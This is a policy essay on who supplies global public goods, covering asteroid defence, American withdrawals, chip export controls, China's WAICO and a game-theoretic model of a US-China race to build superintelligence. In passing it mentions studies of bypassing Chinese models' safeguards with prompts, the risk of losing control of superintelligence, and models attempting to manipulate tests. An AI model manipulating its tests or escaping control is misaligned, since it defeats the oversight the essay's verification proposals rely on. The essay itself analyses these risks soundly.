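Only one of the ten, nuclear non-proliferation, deals directly with an existential threat, though preventing war between great powers matters as well. Non-proliferation works partly through pressure on governments that want a bomb and partly through American promises to defend countries that could build one. Japan and South Korea have not built nuclear weapons in part because of such promises, which work only as long as the two countries believe them. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

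In earlier centuries, states usually formed alliances against any state that was becoming too strong. At the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--The Case for Goliath*, Mandelbaum argued that no such alliance had formed against the United States because nobody felt threatened by it and many gained from what it did. Other countries complained but used its services for free. He expected American voters to end the arrangement. As the large generation born after the Second World War retired, the government would have to raise taxes on the young or cut benefits for the old, and foreign commitments would be an obvious thing to cut instead. "The greatest threat to the U.S. global role is not China, but Medicare," he said, referring to the health insurance programme for older Americans. He predicted that other countries would not pay for the American role, would continue to criticise it, and would miss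 it when it was gone.

Reviewers objected more to the word "government" than to the list of services. Publishers Weekly's *The Case for Goliath* notes that the United States has no worldwide monopoly of force, no power to tax or legislate for the world, and no explicit consent from the people it supposedly governs. Boot, who admired American power, could not see why "world's government" was an improvement on "empire", since the British Empire had also put down piracy and the slave trade. In Harvard Magazine's *On Not Going It Alone* (2006), Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, accepted most of the argument but thought that supplying public goods does not make a country a government. Groups of countries also supply them through international institutions, which Nye called governance.

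Nye also questioned Mandelbaum's claim that the United States acted alone because nobody else would help. After the attacks of September 2001, NATO allies offered to help and the Pentagon at first turned them down. How a powerful country behaves affects how willing others are to follow it. In Indonesia, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from three-quarters in 2000 to 15 per cent in May 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. It rose to 40 per cent in 2005, when Americans brought relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami.

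Anatol Lieven, in a hostile review for The American Prospect (2005), argued that if the United States was the world's government, it was a negligent one. He said that it did almost nothing about climate change and too little about disease, and that Iraq had shown it had neither the power nor the will to rule. Lieven was right about climate. His charge about disease looks unfair in hindsight, because in 2003 President George W. Bush had started PEPFAR, an AIDS programme that the State Department credits with saving about 25 million lives. The American Interest (2006) doubted America's judgement and attention span, and warned that China might become a second and less benign Goliath. The Nation argued that this picture showed a world that was already changing, and that a country so deep in debt could not expect to set the economic rules for long.

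Two decades later, the warning about China has held up well, but so far the one about debt has not. Federal debt has grown enormously, yet the dollar still makes up more than half of the world's currency reserves.

Mandelbaum's prediction was half right. The retreat did come from inside the United States, and the budget pressure was real. Medicare spending rose from about $340 billion in 2005 to more than $1.1 trillion in 2024, and in the 2024 fiscal year the government spent more on interest than on defence. But a government short of money would have made different cuts. The American contribution to the UN's regular budget is about $820 million a year, roughly what the federal government spends in an hour. All foreign aid came to about 1 per cent of federal spending, too little to pay for Medicare, and in January 2026 President Donald Trump called for military spending to rise to $1.5 trillion.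 Trump and many of his voters object to the international role itself, which they see as a bad bargain and a limit on American independence, and would presumably do so even if the budget were balanced.

The prediction that others would not pay also needs correcting. After years of free-riding and heavy American pressure, NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. They will spend the money mostly on their own armed forces, so they are paying to replace the United States as much as to support it.

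Two of Kindleberger's three jobs have changed too. In April 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country, which is the opposite of keeping a market open in bad times. The United States still provides emergency finance, but more selectively. In October 2025 the Treasury arranged a $20 billion credit line for Argentina, and Trump said that American generosity would depend on whether President Javier Milei's party won the coming elections. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, records that by 1989 critics had challenged several of the theory's assumptions, including the assumption that free trade is a public good. A country can withhold loans or market access from governments that displease it, but it would be harder to exclude them from protection against an asteroid.

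### Asteroids

Deflecting an asteroid is the task best suited to a single rich country, and the United States has done more towards it than all other countries combined. NASA-funded surveys have discovered the great majority of the near-Earth asteroids found since 1998, when Congress told the agency to look for those more than a kilometre wide. Astronomers have now found over 90 per cent of these, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region.

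On 26 September 2022 NASA showed that it could move an asteroid. Its DART spacecraft, weighing a little under 600 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across, at 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds. Most of the push came from rock thrown backwards off the surface, which brought the total to about 3.6 times the spacecraft's own momentum. The mission cost around $325 million. The Italian space agency contributed a small camera craft, and in 2024 the European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, to inspect the result.

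Olson's condition is easy to satisfy at that price. Suppose a real mission cost $1 billion and the United States stood to suffer 27 per cent of the damage from an impact, in line with its share of world GDP. It would have reason to pay the whole cost if the mission prevented more than about $3.7 billion in expected damage. That figure is small for an asteroid that could destroy a city, let alone one that could end civilisation.

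The next asteroid scare showed that this reasoning is weaker when the threat is mainly to other countries. On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. By the end of January its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, and on 18 February 2025 it peaked at 3.1 per cent. Such estimates often rise before they fall, because better observations narrow the range of possible paths while the Earth is still inside it. Within another week the chance was close to zero. The places at risk had lain along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia, so the United States would have received hardly any of the benefit of a deflection. India, which has a capable space agency and cities near that line, would have had a stronger reason to act.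 The Americans might well have deflected the asteroid anyway, out of decency or for the prestige, but Olson's arithmetic does not imply that they would have.

Two international groups, both endorsed by the UN General Assembly in 2013, handled the alert. The International Asteroid Warning Network, made up of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. Its first warning was for 2024 YR4. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss what to launch, begins work when such an object is larger than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. The group met in Vienna and decided to wait for better observations, which turned out to be sensible.

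Neither group can order a mission or pay for one. They give governments the same facts at the same time, so that a country in the asteroid's path does not have to rely on a rival's word. Sharing this information would matter more with a larger asteroid. One a kilometre wide has about 240 times the volume of Dimorphos, and unless astronomers found it decades ahead, a nuclear explosion might be the only thing strong enough to move it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space. The United States could probably still carry out the mission alone, but it would want other nuclear powers to know what the rocket was for.

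### Withdrawals, health aid and the Board of Peace

In other areas, the United States has been withdrawing from international cooperation. In a memorandum on 7 January 2026, Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN, saying they were contrary to American interests. The list includes the UN's framework convention on climate change, under which countries negotiate over emissions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. Separate withdrawals from WHO and the Paris climate agreement took effect later that month.

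The world can do without some of these American contributions more easily than others. Climate science will continue, since most of the panel's authors work for universities and the panel doesn't pay them. Emissions cuts add up across countries, so American absence makes the total worse, but other countries' cuts still help. The loss could be more serious for pandemic surveillance, which is only as effective as its weakest link. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In 2025 the American government also rejected new amendments to the international rules on reporting outbreaks.

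The United States has cut its health aid and changed how it provides it. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes of USAID, the government's aid agency, and closed the agency in July. It also announced that it would stop funding Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Congress still provided about $9.4 billion for global health for 2026, far more than Trump had requested. The administration now prefers agreements with one country at a time. Under the first large one, signed in December 2025, Kenya is to receive up to $1.6 billion over five years and to increase its own health spending by $850 million.

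Governments that pay for their own clinics under such agreements may look after them better, and aid organisations had themselves complained for years about parallel systems run by foreigners. But the agreements leave gaps in coverage, because the administration chooses its partners partly for political reasons, and a new virus can emerge in a country that has quarrelled with the United States, as South Africa has. Before 2025, a shared, American-funded system would still have been in place to detect it.

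Trump has not given up on international organisations altogether, and has founded one, the Board of Peace. It began as part of the plan to end the war in Gaza, and in November 2025 the UN Security Council gave it a role there until the end of 2027. The charter that Trump and other leaders signed at Davos on 22 January 2026 doesn't mention Gaza, and gives the Board the general purpose of securing peace in places affected or threatened by conflict.

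The Board of Peace's charter names Trump personally as chairman. The chairman decides which states to invite, and their membership lasts up to three years unless they contribute more than $1 billion in the first year. Members vote, but a decision also needs the chairman's approval. About two dozen states had joined by the first meeting in February 2026, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Indonesia, Hungary and Argentina, and members pledged about $7 billion for Gaza. France, Germany and the United Kingdom stayed out.

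The Board is poorly designed for any global role by the tests of legitimacy that Buchanan and Keohane proposed. It might do some good in Gaza, and a body with one decision-maker can move quickly. But its authority depends on an individual, and a state that joined it to plan for some danger in 2040 would not know who would be making the decisions by then. Its stated work does not include any threat that could endanger all of humanity, except insofar as a local conflict might lead to a nuclear one.

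### Chips and the rules for AI companies

The United States' strongest power over AI abroad is its control of chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced ones to China. The rules also cover advanced chips made in other countries with American technology, software or equipment, as nearly all of them are. A factory in Taiwan therefore needs American permission to make such a chip for a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines.

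American policy on using this power has been unsteady. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. Trump's administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but not the latest model, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions extend to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This had been an obvious gap, because a company that can't buy a chip can train a model just as well on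 one it rents in a third country.

The H200 is still the best chip that China can buy with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own chips, which he thought were many years behind. If he is right about that gap, the controls still constrain China considerably. They also give China a reason to end its dependence on American chips, and once it does, the United States will have much less to withhold.

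The chip controls are, to some extent, a way of governing others. When American officials decide which customers the owner of a data centre in Malaysia may serve, they are making a rule for foreigners and can punish those who break it. But the controls only determine who gets chips. They do not require foreign developers to test models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or stop risky experiments. The American government could attach such conditions to its licences, and the January 2025 rule took a step in that direction by setting security requirements for some foreign data centres. Bessent's stated aim is for American companies to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Other countries are unlikely to see controls with that aim as a law made for everyone's benefit.

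The administration's safety rules apply domestically. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just machines that surpass people.) Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

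All six companies are American. Foreigners would still benefit if the audits prevented an accident, and since the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, rules for a handful of American companies cover much of the world's most advanced work. Like asteroid defence, the Accord lets one country do something useful for everyone without asking them. But the companies made their promises to the White House. A government in Brazil or Kenya has no say in the standards and cannot hold the companies to them if a later president loses interest.

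The administration does not want to turn these promises into international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026). He made an exception on the same trip when he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, that people should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI.

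This reluctance has some justification. A worldwide regulator might be slow, or might be influenced by governments that care more about censoring AI than making it safe, and companies can begin audits in December without waiting for 193 countries to agree on a text. But the worst danger from AI calls for restraint by every capable developer. If a Chinese company built a dangerous system with Chinese chips, the export controls could not stop it and the Accord would not apply to it. The United States would have to negotiate with China or threaten it.

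## China and the organisations it is building

China can also withhold things that other countries need, but it more often gains influence by offering them something. It founds organisations and invites everyone to join, lends money for ports, roads and power stations, and supplies software and other technology cheaply. It also provides training and sends engineers to the committees that write technical standards. These efforts win China support for its positions at the UN, customers for its companies, and influence over rules that other countries will later adopt.

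China also promises to keep the UN at the centre of world affairs and to respect every state's sovereignty, by which it means that outsiders should not tell a government how to run its country. These promises make its organisations easy to join, because autocratic governments won't be criticised over elections and no state has to choose between China and the UN. They also suit China, which resents foreign criticism and has a veto in the Security Council. But an organisation that has promised to leave its members alone has few ways to make them act against their wishes.

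The largest of these offers is the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme to build infrastructure abroad. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, says that more than three-quarters of the world's countries have joined it and that it has produced over 4,000 projects worth more than $1 trillion. Chinese banks lent much of that money, and developing countries as a group now repay China more than they receive from it in new loans.

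China now offers AI as well. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026 at which dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere what Chinese AI models could do for their economies. The timing helped China, because a month earlier the United States had abruptly restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, disrupting the work of foreign companies and governments that relied on them. Many of the Chinese models have open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and alter them, and no government can switch off the copies that users have already downloaded.

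For the same reason, nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert opinions from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová points to studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass with prompts than those of comparable Western ones. Giving such models away wins China friends but makes dangerous AI harder to restrain. Chinese companies may also stop giving them away. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the same collection, argues that these companies earn almost nothing from models that anyone can copy and may lack the money to keep competing.

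### A bank, an initiative and a white paper

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) requires more of its members than any other organisation China has founded. Xi proposed it in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with an authorised capital of $100 billion. The United States urged its allies to stay away, but Britain, Germany, France and Australia joined anyway, and the bank now has about 110 members. Each member has to buy shares, paying a fifth of the price in cash and promising the rest if the bank needs it. Borrowers must follow the bank's environmental and purchasing rules.

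China holds about 26 per cent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The biggest decisions, such as choosing a president or suspending a member, need three-quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. The United States has a similar veto at the International Monetary Fund. China has not always used this position to help its friends. India, which has fought China over their disputed border, has been the largest borrower, and a week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bank put its business in Russia and Belarus on hold. Canada froze its dealings with the bank in 2023 after the bank's former head of communications, a Canadian, said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this.

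The bank helped pay for the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, setting aside up to $20 billion for loans to governments that needed vaccines, hospital equipment or money to keep their economies going.

The Global Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, requires far less of governments. Its five principles are the sovereign equality of states, respect for international law, multilateralism, putting people first, and taking practical action. Almost any government could endorse these, because they don't set a deadline, specify a sum of money or require a government to stop doing anything. China has gathered supporters into a Group of Friends of Global Governance, which hosted the promotional event in Geneva, but these supporters haven't promised to do anything.

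In June 2026 the Chinese government set out its views in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. The white paper is a statement of China's own policy, so it can't commit other countries, and no court could hold China to it. Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the launch to invite all parties to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China was hurrying to set up.

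### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi took up the idea at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed at the end of that month, and by November China counted 38 founding members.

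*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the first 37 countries. There are 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The larger ones include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. The list doesn't include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada or any EU country. Many states outside the Western camp are also missing, including India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore. Thailand isn't on the list either, though its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

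SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population. The true share is about 40 per cent, including China's 17 per cent. India's absence matters a great deal because its membership would raise the total to well over half.

WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out, so the UN doesn't approve its budget or supervise its work. China still won support from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of AI proposals that Xi had made in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say.

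Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source AI, and cooperate with the UN. It may deal only with civilian AI, and none of its tasks involves inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing anyone. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles, but a mandate to "align and coordinate" rules gives it little authority to impose them.

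A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. It must first try to reach consensus and, if every effort fails, can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 states complete their membership, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision, even though they are fewer than half of all the members. China has one vote, like every other member. These rules are ordinary for an international organisation and much more equal than those of Trump's Board of Peace. China kept a veto at the AIIB, where its own money is at stake, and perhaps saw less need for one in a body that can't make it do anything.

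Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one the Universal Postal Union uses to divide its costs among countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice.

A country that signs the WAICO agreement becomes a full member only once its government ratifies it, and the agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it in November 2026. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and was still working to make the organisation operational. Two more ratifications would bring the agreement into force. Magliveras warns that with only three members WAICO could amount to a bilateral arrangement, since any two would make a quorum.

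So far WAICO has mainly collected signatures. The promises that accompanied its launch came from China. According to Caixin Global, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, AI centres shared with regional groups such as the African Union, and the Mazu weather-warning system for 30 countries. If the other 37 members received all the training places, each would get about 27 a year on average. These offers may be worth having, since a good storm warning can save many lives, but China could have made them without a new organisation. Blablová regards WAICO as mostly a framework for what China was already doing with individual countries.

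Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, thinks that training officials and bringing governments together will slowly make China's approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal. Members could then argue for that approach in older and more influential bodies. This is a plausible description of what China hopes for, but Caster expects a good deal of influence from a body that has barely started. Caster also concedes that China's leadership in this field is so far more aspiration than impact.

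### Why technical standards can bind

China has been more successful in existing bodies that write technical standards. The most important of these for AI is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates telephone networks and radio frequencies across borders. Governments and companies send engineers to its study groups, which draft standards called recommendations. These are voluntary but widely followed.

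Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to buy an AI system that advises nurses. Its officials can't judge the competing products themselves, so they require every bidder to pass an ITU test. An American company that wants the contract has to pass too, although its government never agreed to the test and might have voted against it. World Trade Organization rules also push countries to adopt international standards. Members are supposed to base their product regulations on any relevant international standard, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country is therefore fairly safe from a trade complaint if it copies the standard, but may have to defend one it writes itself.

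In March 2025 the ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed institute is leading efforts to turn the standard into a working system of tests. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves."

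This persistence has produced results. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted, and that China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported. But a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, which the telecoms company Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed at the ITU in 2019, stalled after European governments and many engineers objected that it would give states more control over users.

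The engineers who write a test also decide what it leaves out, so a dangerous product can pass a benchmark that measures accuracy but not whether a model will help someone make a virus. Standards are an example of what Barrett calls coordination, and companies adopt them because they want to sell their products. A company that secretly builds a dangerous system it does not intend to sell has no such reason to comply.

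### Reasons to follow China

Many governments like what China offers. Joining WAICO requires little of them and might bring training or computing power. China also looks steadier than the United States at the moment, after so many American withdrawals. In May 2025 China promised WHO $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The United States used to give much more, roughly $640 million a year in 2022 and 2023, but China is at least increasing its contributions.

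China is more willing than the United States to let the UN oversee AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2023 proposals that Guterres referred to, supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. China (2025) submitted the text again to a UN commission, including its statement that AI governance concerns the fate of all humanity. The Trump administration, by contrast, has rejected any central control by international bodies. But supporting a discussion commits China to little, and allowing foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much better evidence of its willingness.

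The Chinese state can also act quickly and on a large scale. In November 2020 its regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest debut in history. The regulators could presumably stop a Chinese AI laboratory just as quickly. Chinese factories make more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, and their low prices have probably cut emissions abroad more than most climate diplomacy has, although China itself burns over half the world's coal.

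The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the Chinese state was very good at making people comply with a decision but much worse at noticing when the decision needed to change. By locking down whole cities, China kept its official death toll to little more than 5,000 until late 2022, by which time the American toll had passed a million. That December, the government dropped nearly all its restrictions at once, while millions of old people still lacked vaccine doses. Outside researchers estimate that between one and two million people died.

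### Reasons for distrust

Detection also went wrong at the start of the pandemic. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but no full genome was public until 11 January, when scientists released one without official permission. The next day the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory responsible for the release. On 20 January, three days before locking down Wuhan, they confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

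After the SARS outbreak, governments widened the international rules to require prompt reports of any disease that might become an international emergency. China accepted those rules, so when COVID-19 appeared it couldn't say, as it could in 2003, that it had no duty to report. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that China still hadn't supplied early genetic data and other information needed to establish the virus's origin. The Chinese government says that it shared information promptly, and has suggested that the virus may have appeared in the United States first. Whatever the virus's origin, officials who expect to be punished for bad news have a reason to delay reporting it, and they would have the same reason after an accident in an AI laboratory.

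China has only one formal defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has dozens of treaty allies. China says that alliances divide the world into hostile blocs and that it prefers partners. This position is reasonable for sharing vaccines but less convincing for pressuring a country that is endangering everyone, because partners who have promised nothing may not help.

Several neighbours also doubt that China will respect their sovereignty. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines under a treaty that China had ratified. China refused to accept the ruling, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In 2020, 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a fight on the two countries' border. India, Japan and the Philippines have stayed out of WAICO, but Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei,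 which have their own disputes with China at sea, have joined. Distrust evidently doesn't prevent governments from accepting training places, but it would matter more if China asked them to let it control something important.

African officials have doubts as well. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's technology commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was catching up, although Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese loans. Cameroon is testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM computer. Both countries belong to WAICO. The US State Department says Chinese partnerships turn into dependency on Chinese infrastructure and inferior standards. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China opposes ideological lines and technological barriers, and that no single major country owns AI. A government with open models can also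 use Chinese and American ones side by side, as Mwasaga intends to do, and depend less on either.

The lack of accountability within China is harder to answer. If a leader breaks an international promise, Chinese journalists cannot investigate it and voters cannot remove him. The Communist Party says that it practises "whole-process people's democracy", consulting people continuously instead of holding contested national elections, and that its results justify its rule. The claim about results appeals to output legitimacy, but China may still fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of moral acceptability because of its treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The UN's human rights office concluded in a 2022 report that this treatment might amount to crimes against humanity. China called the report a fabrication and described its policy as counter-terrorism.

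### Whether they could compel anyone

If a company in Malaysia were training a model that other governments believed could help terrorists design a virus, a fully operational WAICO could pass a resolution asking Malaysia to stop it. The Council would first seek a consensus and, failing that, could pass the resolution by a two-thirds vote. The agreement provides no inspectors to check whether the company had stopped and no penalty if it hadn't. If the computers belonged to Malaysia's armed forces, the matter would be outside WAICO's remit. If the company were Chinese, China's government could quickly shut it down without asking WAICO, but the other members could not force it to do so. The Council would have no authority over an American company.

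The AIIB could stop lending to a country that refused to cooperate, which might influence a poor borrower but would make no difference to the United States. The Global Governance Initiative and the white paper contain no obligations that anyone could enforce.

When China wants to compel another country, it acts alone, usually through trade. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, which the world needed. Over the following months China tried to discourage the inquiry by putting heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocking other imports, including coal. It gave technical reasons, such as unfair pricing, but its diplomats made clear that they were angry about the inquiry. Australia didn't withdraw its call, and it found other buyers for much of what it sold. China lifted the restrictions between 2023 and 2024.

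China has a stronger hold over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electric motors and weapons, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. When it began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025, several foreign car factories had to stop work within weeks. In October it announced that even goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained small amounts of its rare earths, a rule similar to the American one on chips. China suspended that extension for a year after Xi met Trump at the end of the month. Each country could now seriously damage the other's industries, but would have to expect retaliation.

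## A bargain between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can force the other to give up something it badly wants, but they could agree that both will hold back. Where a threat calls for restraint, such a bargain removes the share of the danger that the two countries would have caused, so it promises most for advanced AI. They had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, and if both stopped training dangerous systems, few others could continue. They also emit about 45 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide and have slightly less than half of its nuclear warheads. Russia has most of the other warheads, so a bargain on nuclear arms would have to include it. An asteroid mission needs only one capable country, and a campaign against a disease depends on reaching places where neither government can guarantee access.

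In the 2000s the economist Fred Bergsten, founder of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, proposed a "G2" of the United States and China as an informal steering committee for the world economy. The two governments would settle their differences on trade, exchange rates and climate, then take the results to existing bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. In 2009 Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, extended the idea to security. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, rejected the idea, saying that one or two countries could not solve the world's problems. Donald Trump revived the name in October 2025, when he announced that "the G2" was about to meet in South Korea. The idea is hard to reconcile with China's promise to treat all states as equals.

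The United States and China have come closest to a working G2 on climate. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national emissions targets together, which showed other governments that the biggest emitters would take part in a global agreement. Nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later, though the United States has since left it twice.

### Two descriptions of the race

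Suppose each country must choose between restraining itself and racing to build superintelligence. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the United States, on an invented scale. The values for China are the same with the positions reversed.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| US races, expecting to control what it builds | 5 | 1 |
| US races, expecting to lose control of it | 2 | 1 |

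If American leaders expect to control a superintelligence, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing to build one is better for them whether China holds back (5 against 3) or races too (1 against 0). Chinese leaders reason the same way, so both countries race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

If American leaders expect to lose control of what they build, winning the race is worth only 2 to them, less than the 3 they get if both countries hold back. They would then prefer restraint as long as China also holds back, which game theorists call an assurance game. Both countries may still race out of fear, because a country that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability that American leaders assign to China holding back. Restraint is then worth 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so restraint is the better choice if *q* is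 greater than one half. Talks, visits and open research could raise *q* far enough without inspections. They would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is worth more at every value of *q*.

The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. If Chinese leaders fear losing control and American leaders don't, China would like to hold back but expects the United States to race, so it races too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

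### How much verification would be enough

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that China is keeping an agreement and the United States is considering whether to cheat. Keeping it too is worth 3. Cheating is worth 5 if China doesn't notice, but only 1 if it does, because China then starts racing as well. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

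5(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 5 − 4*p*

on average. This is less than 3 once *p* exceeds one half, so inspectors who miss two cheats in five would still be good enough.

The threshold rises steeply with the value of the prize and falls with the severity of the penalty. If sole possession of a superintelligence were worth 20 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 89 per cent. If the prize stayed at 5 but other countries imposed sanctions that reduced a detected cheat's payoff from 1 to −5, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

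Deterrence also depends on timing. Inspectors who have a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any one year have a 66 per cent chance of finding it within three years, which would deter a slow project but not one that needs only a year. If they find it when the cheat has almost finished, the cheat might lose very little. If its payoff after detection were 4, cheating would be worthwhile even if detection were certain.

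False alarms also weaken the agreement by reducing the payoff from honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in five, and the agreement then collapses, that payoff falls to 2.6 and the threshold rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

The model leaves out other countries and treats the United States and China as single decision-makers, but a company or military agency might cheat without its government's knowledge. It also assumes that inspections have no drawbacks, but inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also learn how their hosts' best models work. Nobody knows the real payoffs. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent world domination might value it so highly that no realistic inspection could deter a secret project.

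Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without using a mathematical model. Wagman, who has chaired the risk group of an international body that fights money laundering, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that a more realistic aim is to make cheating sufficiently easy to detect and damaging to the cheater. Under this proposal, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs rather than a general speed limit. Examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. When these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

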